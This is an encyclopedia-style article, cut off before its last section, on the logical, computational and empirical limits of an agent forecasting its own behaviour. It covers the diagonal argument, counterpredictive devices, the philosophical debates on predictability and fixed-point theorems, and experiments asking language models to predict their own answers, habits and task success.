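# Limits on self-prediction: how far an agent can forecast its own behavior, and what follows when it cannot

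## What it means for an agent to forecast its own behavior

Self-prediction is an agent's attempt to say in advance what it will do. The agent can be a person, an organization, a computer program, or anything else that takes one course of action when it could have taken another. People predict their own behavior constantly. Somebody who promises to arrive by six, or who keeps no biscuits in the house because they expect they would eat them all, is relying on such a forecast. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers argued over whether these forecasts are possible at all, largely because of what the answer might mean for free will. Economists and sociologists worried about a related problem, that a published forecast changes the behavior it describes. More recently, AI researchers have begun asking language models to predict their own answers and checking whether the predictions are correct.

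Self-prediction is awkward because the forecaster and the thing it forecasts are the same system. The sociologist Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. But an agent's prediction about its own choice can influence that choice, because the same mind or program holds the prediction and makes the choice.

In the simplest case, an agent about to choose between two options, A and B, must first say which one it will take. It then chooses, and anyone can compare the choice with the prediction.

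A self-forecast is a prediction an agent states about its own future behavior, either as a plain yes or no ("I will choose A") or as a probability ("70% that I choose A"). It differs from a decision, though the two can sound alike. In *Self-Prediction*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophical debate, Oldenquist (1967) noted that a person who claims to know what they will decide tomorrow may have decided already. In that case, the only thing left to forecast is whether they will stick to the decision.

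Here are three agents who face the A/B choice and differ only in how they react to their own forecast.

| Agent | Choice after forecasting A | Choice after forecasting B | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | A | A | A only |
| Obliging | A | B | either |
| Contrary | B | A | neither |

The steady agent takes A whatever it has predicted, so its prediction can be right or wrong. The obliging agent does what it predicts, so it is always right, while the contrary agent does the opposite and is always wrong. Oldenquist's example of a contrary agent is Jones, who predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better. Contrariness doesn't require pride, however. Oldenquist also imagines a machine, which nobody would credit with free will, that does y when fed a punched card predicting x, and x when fed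 a card predicting y.

When forecasts are probabilities, a function must replace the table. If the agent makes or announces a forecast that it will choose A with probability p, the response function f gives the probability f(p) that it then chooses A. Researchers who study predictions that affect their own targets use the term "response function", including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) in *Performative Prediction*. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after any effect it has on the agent's choice.

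Suppose an agent would choose A 90% of the time if nobody asked, but the more confidently it announces A, the more it leans toward B, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If it announces 90%, the probability of A drops to 45%. If it announces 60%, the probability of A is 0.9 − 0.3, which is 60%. So 0.6 is a fixed point, and the only one this agent has. (Every continuous response function has at least one.)

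A forecast is self-defeating if it makes what it predicts less likely, as here, and self-fulfilling if it makes it more likely. Both effects come in degrees. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses the formula f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q for the probability of an act after a forecast of p, where q is the probability without any forecast and α runs from 0 (no influence) to 1 (whatever the agent forecasts becomes the true probability). If α is 0.5 and q is 30%, an agent that forecasts an 80% chance of choosing A raises that chance to 55%. The forecast is self-fulfilling because it made A more likely, but it is still 25 points too high.

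Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", used it more narrowly, for a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. One of his examples is a self-forecast, in which an anxious student is convinced of failing, worries instead of studying, and fails. (He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy".) *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) adds the condition that at least some of the people involved do not see their own part in the result. Self-forecasts in general need not meet either condition. A person who tells a friend "I'll run on Sunday", and runs partly because they said so, may understand that the announcement helped cause the run.

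### Five ways to be wrong

A self-forecast can fail for quite different reasons, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

A contrary agent does the opposite of whatever it announces, so it cannot truthfully say whether it will choose A or B. This is a problem of logic, which more thought or better data won't fix. An outsider can predict the same agent perfectly by working out what it will announce and not telling it the prediction. Keeping the agent's own forecast away from whatever makes the choice avoids the problem, and asking for a probability instead of a yes or no sometimes allows a true answer. The diagonal argument proves that no predictor is right about everything by constructing a contrary agent for any given predictor.

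An agent may also lack the time or computing power to forecast its choice, even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose the choice takes an hour of calculation and the forecast is due in ten minutes. The surest way to find the correct forecast is self-simulation, which means running in advance all or part of the process that will produce the choice. But the full run takes an hour, so it would miss the deadline. The agent would need more time, a faster machine, or a shortcut that gives up some accuracy.

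Sometimes the agent has enough time but lacks information. It may not know what option B involves, may never have faced a similar choice, or may have no record of its past choices. More evidence would solve the problem. This case is interesting for self-forecasts because the agent may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use and an equally capable outside observer cannot. Without privileged access, the agent has to learn about itself from the same evidence that outside observers can use.

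A forecast can also change the act it predicts. The agent with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p may know everything about itself, including that it picks A 90% of the time when left alone. But if it announces 90%, it picks A only 45% of the time. Unlike the contrary agent, it could have made an accurate forecast of 60%, but to find that number it must account for the effect of its own announcement. It could also avoid this effect by not announcing the forecast. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't influence events, from public ones, which do, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the distinction to machine learning. The distinction is less clear for a person predicting their own behavior, because they know the forecast when they act, even if they never say it aloud.

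Finally, forecasts can be biased, meaning that they err consistently in one direction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measure bias as the average of forecast minus actual rate, so a negative number means that the agent understates how often it does something. If an agent forecasts 80% where the truth is 60%, and 50% where the truth is 30%, subtracting 20 points corrects both forecasts. If it instead forecasts 80% on every occasion, subtracting 20 points may fix the average, but the agent still cannot tell the occasions on which it will choose A from the others. It needs more information to do that, and adjusting the scale cannot supply it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* when they ask whether a new way of questioning an AI system merely lowers all its estimates or lowers the wrong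 ones more.

All five failures look the same from outside, because in each case the agent predicted A and did B. Experiments can tell them apart. If the forecasts become accurate again when the choosing agent never sees them, the cause was feedback or logic. If they become accurate again with a longer deadline, the cause was too little time to compute them.

### Language models as test subjects

People remember what they said, so experiments of that kind are hard to run on them and much easier to run on language models. This is one reason so much of the recent evidence comes from models.

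A language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole conversation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The answer is a sampled output, so running the same prompt again may give a different one. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw, according to a University of New Mexico teaching page. Low values make the likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the model in effect takes the top token each time. Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. According to an error message quoted by a user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one GPT-5 model supports only the default value of 1.

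The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines fine-tuning as further training of a model that has already been through its main training. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the behavior, so a self-forecast that was accurate before may no longer be.

A model's weights don't change between rounds of training, and a new conversation carries over nothing from earlier ones unless someone puts it in the prompt. An experimenter can therefore give a model the A/B choice a hundred times under identical conditions and count how often it picks A. If it picks A in 63 runs, its rate of choosing A is about 63%, and a forecast of 90% was too high by about 27 percentage points. The experimenter can also ask for the forecast in one conversation and present the choice in another, which keeps the forecast private.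 Or they can put different forecasts in the prompt and count the choices that follow each, which measures the response function point by point.

### One answer, a habit, a success

The question "What will you do?" can mean several things, and an agent that answers it well in one sense may answer it badly in another.

The narrowest form of self-prediction is single-response prediction, where the agent forecasts a property of its answer to one given prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models, for example, whether their output for a given input would be an even or an odd number. They then ran the input in a separate conversation at temperature 0 and compared the output with the forecast. They asked about a property of the output because a model could reproduce the output itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the question.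 To say that the answer would have been even, the model has to work out the answer without writing it down first. Binder and colleagues also tested forecasts of the spread of answers at temperature 1, where there is no single right answer.

A dispositional prediction is about a habit, meaning how often the agent behaves in a certain way across many situations. One habit Blandfort and Pawar study is sycophancy, which they measure as how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when a user pushes back. They record the rate separately for each exam subject, over repeated samples, and ask the model to predict it. A single trial run could not establish the rate, because a rate is a property of the whole collection of cases. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this makes habits harder to report. A property of one answer is present somewhere in the computation that produces that answer, whereas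 a rate across hundreds of situations is present only in the weights that would produce all the answers.

The remaining target is success at a task. Kaddour and colleagues define it as the probability that an agent running on a given model completes the task, given the information available at the time. They ask for this estimate before, during and after the attempt. Success differs from the other targets because it depends on the world as well as the agent. A programmer can know exactly what change they will make to the code but not whether it will work, or be sure they will fix a bug without knowing how. Overconfidence is the amount by which the average estimate exceeds the actual success rate.

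Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, wanted models to make their forecasts before attempting a task. Some models, however, write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and on a short programming task that reasoning can contain the entire solution. The model would then be reviewing finished work instead of forecasting, so the researchers set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero on the short tasks.

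### Scoring a forecast

A single yes/no forecast turns out right or wrong, but a single forecast of 70% is neither, whatever the agent does, so probabilities have to be checked by comparing many forecasts with what the agent did.

The usual first check is calibration. Of 100 acts forecast at 60%, about 60 should happen, and of 100 forecast at 90%, about 90. When the forecast influences the act, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, applies the same standard to what happens after that influence. A person who knows that an agent's forecasts are calibrated can plan for the total number of acts that will occur. But calibration doesn't show which ones will occur, as Höltgen (2026) observes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*.

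For yes/no events, University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines the Brier score as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the act happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an agent chooses A in 7 runs out of 10 and forecasts a 90% chance of A each time, seven runs contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and three contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. Forecasting 70% each time would have scored 0.21, and forecasting 100% would have scored 0.30.

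*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the general rule. If the true rate is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misstating the rate. The second comes from the uncertainty of the act itself, and no choice of p reduces it. In the example, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 even though it matches the true rate.

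Two forecasters can both be calibrated and still get different scores. Suppose the agent picks A 90% of the time in the morning and 10% of the time in the evening, and makes equally many choices in each. Always forecasting a 50% chance of A is calibrated and scores 0.25. Forecasting 90% in the morning and 10% in the evening is also calibrated, but scores 0.09.

The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they thought. He wrote that a forecaster who gives only probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His original score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure. In his worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the actual forecasts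 scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 that a constant forecast of 30% would have scored.

Under scores with this property, called proper scoring rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. This holds only if the report does not affect the outcome, a condition that *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) sets out to relax. Brier's forecasters met the condition because their forecasts did not affect the rain. An agent forecasting its own choice, however, can also improve its score by making the choice more predictable.

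## Why no agent can predict everything it will do

Some of an agent's predictions about itself will fail no matter how much it knows or how carefully it calculates. Alan Turing proved a closely related result about computer programs in 1936. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers arguing about free will developed a version for physical systems, now known as the paradox of predictability. The basic proof is only a few lines long, and people have read much more into it than it supports.

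### The diagonal argument

Suppose a program called P is a perfect predictor. Given the text of any program and an input for it, P prints what that program will output. For simplicity, assume that every program outputs 0, outputs 1, or runs forever, and that P prints "never" for a program that runs forever.

Now write another program, D, which works like this:

1. D receives the text of some program as its input.
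2. D runs P to find out what that program outputs when its input is its own text.
3. If P prints 1, D outputs 0. If P prints 0 or "never", D outputs 1.

Suppose D is given its own text. In step 2, D runs P to predict its own output. If P prints 1, D outputs 0, and if P prints anything else, D outputs 1. P is wrong about D in every case, so P is not a perfect predictor. D can be built if P can, because D is just P with a couple of lines added.

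The name of the argument comes from a table. List all programs down the side, put the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on across the top, and write each program's outputs in its row. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, arranges the outputs of decision-making programs this way. The top left corner might look like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
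| Program 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 1, 0, and flipping each digit gives 1, 0, 0, 1. A program with those outputs would differ from Program 1 on input 1, from Program 2 on input 2, and so on, so it can't be in the table. The table contains every program, so no such program can exist. But D would be such a program, and anyone with a perfect P could write it.

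Turing asked whether any procedure can examine a program and determine whether it will ever stop. A program written to print the final digit of pi, for example, runs forever (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code, stops if the result is "runs forever", and loops forever if the result is "stops". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no procedure works for every program. The same article describes a pinball machine, devised by the physicist Cristopher Moore, in which the arrangement of the bumpers acts as the program and the place where the ball exits is the output. The machine can do whatever a computer can, so no method can determine for every arrangement whether the ball will ever come out.

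These results show that every predictor gets some program wrong, but there need not be a single program that all predictors get wrong. If an actual, imperfect predictor always prints something, the program D built from it always finishes. Anyone can then run D to find out what it does and write that answer into a different predictor. The second predictor will also fail, but on a different program, one built from it.

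Turing's theorem does not by itself limit ordinary forecasts. Syrakos (2024) points out in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that anyone can learn the state of a program after a trillion steps by running it that long, but it may be impossible to find out whether the program will ever do some particular thing. Likewise, a perfect simulation of a person might cover the next 50 years, or the next 1,000, without settling whether an immortal version of that person would ever start smoking. A forecast of what somebody will choose at noon tomorrow covers a finite period, so an argument against it has to involve telling the agent the forecast or counting the steps needed to compute it.

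### A box with two lights

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green one. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. Oldenquist's punched-card machine was another. Syrakos writes one as a program of about a dozen lines that reads in "true" or "false" and prints the other. Even a user who understands the code completely can't type in a correct prediction.

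Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put this in symbols. P now stands for the prediction, 0 or 1, and A for the action. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the device's wiring ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. In terms of response functions, neither possible forecast is a fixed point.

Rummens and Cuypers add that the predictor can know what the device will do and still be unable to enter a correct prediction. Suppose the predictor enters 0 by default whenever it cannot find a solution. Then the device will do 1, and everybody, including the predictor, can know this in advance. But if the predictor entered 1 instead, the device would do 0.

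### Popper, MacKay, Scriven and their critics

In 1950, Karl Popper published a two-part paper arguing that even classical physics contains limits on prediction. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he gave three arguments that a physical predictor cannot fully foresee its own future. Two of them amount to the claim that it cannot describe its own describing, or hold enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness results, which show that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper reasoned that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer whether its own information is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a predictor does not have to address that question. One could build it to return an error message to any question about mathematics, and that response would be easy to predict.

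Donald MacKay, writing from 1960 on, focused on whether a person could believe a prediction about their own choice. He imagined a brain that works like clockwork and a computer that has all the facts about it. The computer predicts what the brain's owner will choose, but if the owner reads the prediction, their brain changes from the state the computer used in its calculation. MacKay concluded that a choice remains "logically indeterminate" for the chooser until they make it, even if everything in the universe follows fixed laws.

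Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay demanded too much of a true prediction by requiring it to hold whether or not the person hears or believes it. What people do often depends on what they have heard and what they believe, and a prediction can take that into account. Some choices also pass MacKay's test. A steady agent, which takes A whatever anyone tells it, can believe the forecast "I will take A" without making it false.

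Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show a stronger result that doesn't depend on announcing the prediction. One of his examples is a driver whose insurer turns down an application for collision cover. The driver can infer the insurer's forecast without being told, and may drive more carefully because of it. Scriven then supposed a chooser who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information, and can work out everything it implies before choosing. If the information implied that the chooser would take A, the chooser would take B, so some of the information would have to be false. The same argument applies if it implied B. Accurate information therefore can't imply either choice, and the predictor can't derive a forecast from it, even a private one.

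He also considered the case in which the predictor and the chooser are the same person, and noted that it would be simple to program a computer to be contrary. He allowed that a predictor might guess correctly, since his theorem concerns only predictions that somebody has grounds to trust.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson identified a hidden assumption in this argument. To predict the chooser, the predictor has to work through the chooser's calculations, and to defy the predictor, the chooser has to work through the predictor's. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other has. If the chooser has 1,000 steps, a predictor with 1,001 can finish and be right. If the chooser has 1,002, it can finish and prove that predictor wrong. But they can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. Scriven's argument requires both to finish.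 If the predictor runs out of steps, its failure shows only that it needed more computing power.

If Scriven lets the chooser take as long as it likes, the predictor may do the same, and then neither ever stops and the chooser never chooses. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, some chooser defeats it, but they deny that any single chooser defeats every predictor. Both claims seem right. The diagonal argument establishes no more than this about programs.

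Scriven's version, in which the forecast is secret, depends on who can compute more, but announcing the forecast removes that dependence. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to write down 0 or 1 at a set time, and the device reads the number before it acts. The device then only has to reverse the digit, so a faster predictor does no better. Self-prediction normally fits the announced version, because an agent knows its own forecast when it acts.

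### Predicting from inside and from outside

Rummens and Cuypers trace the paradox to the predictor's location inside the universe. An observer outside the universe who knows its starting state and laws can work out that the predictor will enter 0 and that the box will therefore do 1. The observer then predicts 1. This prediction cannot affect the box, so a correct prediction is always available. For a predictor inside the universe, entering a number is a physical event like any other, so the starting state and the laws already settle both which number it enters and what the box does. Requiring the two to match adds a further condition, which those events may or may not meet.

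They also say that when an action depends on the prediction, there will generally be no correct prediction, and that a device which obeys every prediction is a rare exception. This is too pessimistic for yes/no choices. Of the steady, obliging and contrary agents, only the contrary one has no correct prediction. How common contrary agents are depends on facts about agents, which logic doesn't settle.

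A predictor inside the universe can have the advantages of an outside one if its prediction has no significant effect on what it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers observe that astronomers calculating Jupiter's orbit can ignore the gravitational pull of their own calculations. Someone's choice can be predicted in the same way if they don't learn the prediction before choosing. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács gives the example of someone who correctly predicts how Jacob will vote and mails him the prediction, so that he reads it only after voting.

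Takács also reports an objection by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who thinks that secrecy and distance don't matter. If Jacob can run the same procedure as the predictor, he can work out the prediction and defy it. This is Scriven's argument again, and Lewis and Richardson's answer still applies, because Jacob has to finish the calculation before the polls close.

Unpredictability may still seem puzzling in a universe governed by strict laws. A universe is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time fix its state at every later time. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in such a universe and could calculate its whole future. It seems that a large enough computer with good enough data could do the same, so it should be able to predict the box.

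Ismael argues that a deterministic universe need not contain an all-knowing predictor, or "natural oracle". The complete state of the universe fixes what happens next, but no list of particular facts does, however long it is. Even given everything that has happened so far in some region, the laws allow an event a moment later either to occur or not, because something not on the list could interfere. To rule this out, the predictor would have to know that its list contains everything, and something inside the universe can never establish that by collecting more facts. Relativity adds to the problem because nothing travels faster than light, so some of the influences on tomorrow's event are still too far away for any signal from them to have arrived today.

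Syrakos thinks this has nothing to do with the paradox, since the user of his short program lacks no information. He is right about the program, but missing information is only half of Ismael's explanation. It explains why there need be no oracle. The other half is interference, which explains why somebody who knows everything about the box still can't enter a correct prediction. The prediction is one of the causes of the box's behavior, and any calculation of that behavior has to include it. The predictor must therefore predict its own prediction, then revise it in light of that, then revise it again.

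### Does the paradox refute determinism?

Takács argues that limits on self-prediction refute at least what Popper called scientific determinism, the view that laws govern every event and that someone with enough data could in principle calculate every event beforehand. Takács imagines a superintelligent computer that must predict whether a blue or a red bulb will be lit at noon by pressing the matching button at 11:59. A sensor detects which button it presses and lights the other bulb. The computer cannot predict correctly, so Takács concludes that not every event is predictable and scientific determinism is false.

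Syrakos draws the opposite lesson from a row of dominoes. A heavy block can stand in either of two slots near the last domino. In one slot it props the domino up, and in the other it leaves the domino free to fall. Someone who knows all this must predict whether the last domino will fall, signaling "it will fall" by putting the block where it props the domino up and "it will stand" by putting it in the other slot. No prediction can succeed under this rule. Syrakos then restates the task without the word "prediction", as making the domino fall while the block props it up or making it stand while nothing holds it. Nobody would take failure at this task as a discovery about the laws of nature. The dominoes still follow those laws, and the predictions fail because the rule for signaling them is rigged.

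The two mostly disagree about how to define determinism. A box with two lights refutes determinism if the definition includes the claim that something inside the universe can predict and announce everything. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the past and the laws fix the future. The paradox relies on that narrower claim, because the prediction is sure to fail only if the wiring is sure to work. Scriven had already separated the two ideas in 1965. He held that his theorem disproves determinism understood as predictability in principle, but not the idea that every choice has an explanation that someone could give afterwards. Takács defends the wider definition partly because physicists have presented quantum mechanics as a denial of predictability. That may be a reason to care about predictability, but it's a weak reason to include it in the definition of determinism.

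Takács adapts another argument from MacKay, this one specifically against self-prediction. In it, Peter's brain computes what he will decide, Peter reads the result on a screen, and reading it changes his brain. The computation did not allow for that change, so the prediction may be out of date as soon as he has seen it. If he computes a new one, reading it will change his brain again. Takács concludes that self-prediction is impossible, but the argument supports only the weaker claim that a prediction made this way is not guaranteed to be right. Reading that he will have coffee changes Peter's brain, but he may still have coffee. To show that the prediction is false, Takács would have to assume that Peter wants to defy it.

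Dzhafarov, in a review of Syrakos's paper, describes a purer case: an all-knowing demon tries to predict whether it will move in exactly one hour. It knows that it can go against any prediction it makes, so it never makes one. He calls this "predictive paralysis". Here too, the problem comes from the demon's readiness to act against its own predictions. A demon without this inclination could predict that it would stay still, and then do so.

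### What it costs to simulate oneself

A program can contain a complete description of itself, contrary to a common suspicion about why self-prediction fails. The logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938 with what is now called the recursion theorem. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own text. The method is a kind of quotation, and it also works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". D can likewise produce its own text, so it does not need to receive that text as input.

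Syrakos gives a different argument that a computer cannot predict itself, but a clock is a counterexample. Suppose that after 5 seconds a computer had worked out its complete state at 10 seconds. That state would include its prediction for 20 seconds, which would include its prediction for 40, and so on forever. Syrakos concludes that a finite memory would have to hold an infinite amount of information, which is impossible unless the machine is idle. A clock is not idle, yet if it has a twelve-hour dial and starts at twelve, doubling the hour it shows gives the hour it will show when twice as much time has passed. One reading is enough to work out all the later ones in the series because they follow a simple rule. A complicated machine's future may follow no rule that is quicker to apply than running the machine, in which case the obstacle to self-prediction is time rather than memory.

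How much time can be made exact. Suppose an agent must simulate its entire run, from start to finish, before it acts. Let T be the number of steps in the run. Simulating T steps one by one takes at least cT steps, where c is at least 1 because the agent cannot run a copy of itself faster than it runs itself. Reading the result and acting on it takes k more steps, where k is above 0. All of this is part of the run, so

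T ≥ cT + k.

If c = 1 and k = 1, T must be at least T + 1. A larger c raises this lower bound further, so no finite T can satisfy it. In practice, the agent starts a simulation of itself, which starts another simulation, and so on, and the agent never acts.

This rules out simulating the whole run, including the simulation, but an agent can still simulate the part that leads to a particular decision. If it needs 1,000 steps to decide between A and B, it can run those steps once, announce the result, then run them again and act. That takes a little over 2,000 steps, and the forecast will be correct as long as the second pass ignores the announcement. Arguably, though, the agent is making the decision early rather than forecasting it.

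Prediction is harder when the predictor must answer within a deadline of t steps. Someone can then use the recursion theorem to write an agent that runs the predictor on the agent's own code for t steps and does the opposite of what it predicts. The agent acts slightly after step t, so the prediction arrives in time but is wrong. If the predictor gives no answer by step t, it has also failed. A predictor with several times as many steps could run the agent to see what it does, but someone could then write another agent to defeat that predictor, and so on, as in Lewis and Richardson's contest.

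Lloyd proves a general version, extending a theorem by the computer scientists Hartmanis and Stearns. He considers programs that must decide yes or no within a time limit, with silence counting as no. Some program can predict all of these decisions. But if it could always do so within the same limit, then a program that reverses the predictor's answers along the diagonal could meet the limit too, which leads to the same contradiction as before. So any general method of predicting the decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions do. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that the reversed diagonal can be computed in time proportional to the square of the limit, which is on the order of a million steps for a limit of 1,000.

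Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free. Even if their brains are entirely deterministic, they cannot know what they will decide until they have thought it through. In a passage quoted in *Free agency and determinism* (2021), he writes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand "without effectively simulating the entire decision-making process". This goes further than his theorem, which shows that any method covering all deciders must be slow on some of them. The theorem does not show that predicting takes as long as deciding on average, which Lloyd also claims, or that any particular person's decision has no shortcut. Most people, for example, can predict whether they will accept a free holiday without thinking it through.

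Ismael objects that computation is not the main obstacle, because even someone who could simulate their decision instantly could look at the result and do something else. Her objection holds for agents that would use the result that way. But if an agent has no wish to contradict itself and only needs to know by ten o'clock what it will decide at eleven, Lloyd's computational limit is the one that matters.

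### Limits that no computer can remove

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that no amount of computing power would remove the limits altogether, although a faster machine can always beat a given deadline. Wolpert treats measuring instruments, forecasting computers and memories as one kind of thing, an "inference device". Somebody sets up the device and puts a yes/no question to it, and it gives an answer. The setup, the question and the answer are all physical facts about the universe that the device belongs to. Wolpert needs only this assumption to prove that there are facts the device cannot reliably infer. His results don't depend on chaos, quantum randomness or any particular laws of physics, and they would apply even to a machine that could solve the halting problem.

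In Ismael's example of such a fact, someone asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer is wrong, because displaying "no" makes "yes" correct and displaying "yes" makes "no" correct.

Adding more devices doesn't remove the limit. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) considers a version of Laplace's intelligence that builds a second predictor to answer the question the first cannot, and then an overseer to choose between them. But the two predictors and the overseer together form a bigger device, and the theorem applies to that device too. The theorem holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, so it doesn't depend on infinite lists of programs.

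These theorems are very general, but they may rule out very little. The question a device cannot answer correctly may concern only its own next answer. The device could still be right about the weather, the stock market and nearly everything else it will do.

### Agents that predict themselves easily

Many agents can predict their own behavior without difficulty. A program that prints "I will output 0", counts to a billion and then outputs 0 has forecast itself correctly without simulating anything. A program that chooses option A before noon and option B afterwards can also forecast its choice correctly by checking the clock. The diagonal argument does not apply to these programs because neither contains a step that reads the forecast and does the opposite. Similarly, a person who is told they will help a neighbor mend a shed, and who was already happy to do so, can accept the prediction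 and still help.

An agent that sometimes acts against its own forecasts may do so only rarely. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices a day and on 10 of them looks up its own yes/no forecast and does the opposite. Its forecasts will be wrong for those 10, but the proofs don't rule out its being right about the other 990. Lloyd notes that any method of predicting decisions must fail some of the time, though better methods can keep lowering the failure rate. He adds that no general procedure can sort the predictable decisions from the unpredictable ones in advance, so even a very accurate forecaster may be unable to say exactly which of its forecasts will be wrong.

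Scriven thought that a chooser determined to defy prediction could defeat approximate forecasts too. If the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, the chooser can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. For a forecast of 30%, the chooser would aim for 70%. But this method fails when the forecast is 50%, because the chooser would then aim for 50%, as predicted.

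## When an announced forecast can still be true

Scriven's chooser, which responds to a forecast of 30% by aiming for 70%, has the response function f(p) = 1 − p and a single fixed point at 1/2. It can make a 50% forecast come true if it has some way to act at random, such as flipping a coin. The forecast is accurate but nearly useless, because anyone could announce 50% and score just as well without knowing anything about the agent.

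Announcing a probability instead of a yes/no forecast makes a true forecast possible for the agent with the coin, but not for every contrary agent. Suppose an agent takes A whenever the announced probability of A is below 1/2, and takes B otherwise. Then f(p) is 1 for every p below 1/2 and 0 for every other p. Only 0 and 1 could be fixed points, because f has no other values, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so no announced probability is correct.

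### Continuity and the forecasts of 1954

Only one of the two agents has a response function that jumps. A response function is continuous if a small enough change in the forecast always makes only a small change in the probability of the act. Every continuous f has a fixed point. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so if it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the probabilities of A, B and C.

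Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, since publishing them can make them false. Two papers in 1954 used Brouwer's theorem to argue against him. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls that sway voters, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with the price of a commodity.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out Grunberg and Modigliani's model. A forecaster announces a price P, suppliers adjust their expectations and output, and the market arrives at the price R(P). Suppose that wheat would sell at 120 dollars a ton if nobody announced anything, and that R(P) = 150 − 0.5P. If the forecaster announces 120, farmers plant more and the price falls to 90. An announcement of 100 leads to a price of 100. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct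 public forecast exists whenever R is continuous and bounded. They concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is the ordinary one of making a correct private prediction.

Brouwer's theorem shows that some forecast will stay true once announced, but not which one. To find it, the forecaster has to know how the outcome depends on the announcement, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never learn this. An agent forecasting itself likewise has to know how it reacts to its own forecasts.

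Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data.

The assumption of continuity can also fail. Votes come in whole numbers, so an election result can't vary continuously with a published poll. If each of 10,000 voters changes sides at a different published figure, the result moves in steps of a hundredth of a percentage point, and some forecast will be right to within one step. The error can be much larger if thousands of voters change sides at the same figure. An agent that chooses between A and B without randomizing is like an electorate of one. Its response function is either flat, like the steady agent's, or jumps between 0 and 1.

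Upward jumps in f alone cannot rule out a true forecast. For example, an agent that takes A exactly when the forecast is at least 1/2 has fixed points at 0 and at 1. Only a downward jump, like that of the agent with the cutoff, can leave f with no point where f(p) = p.

### Randomizing the forecast

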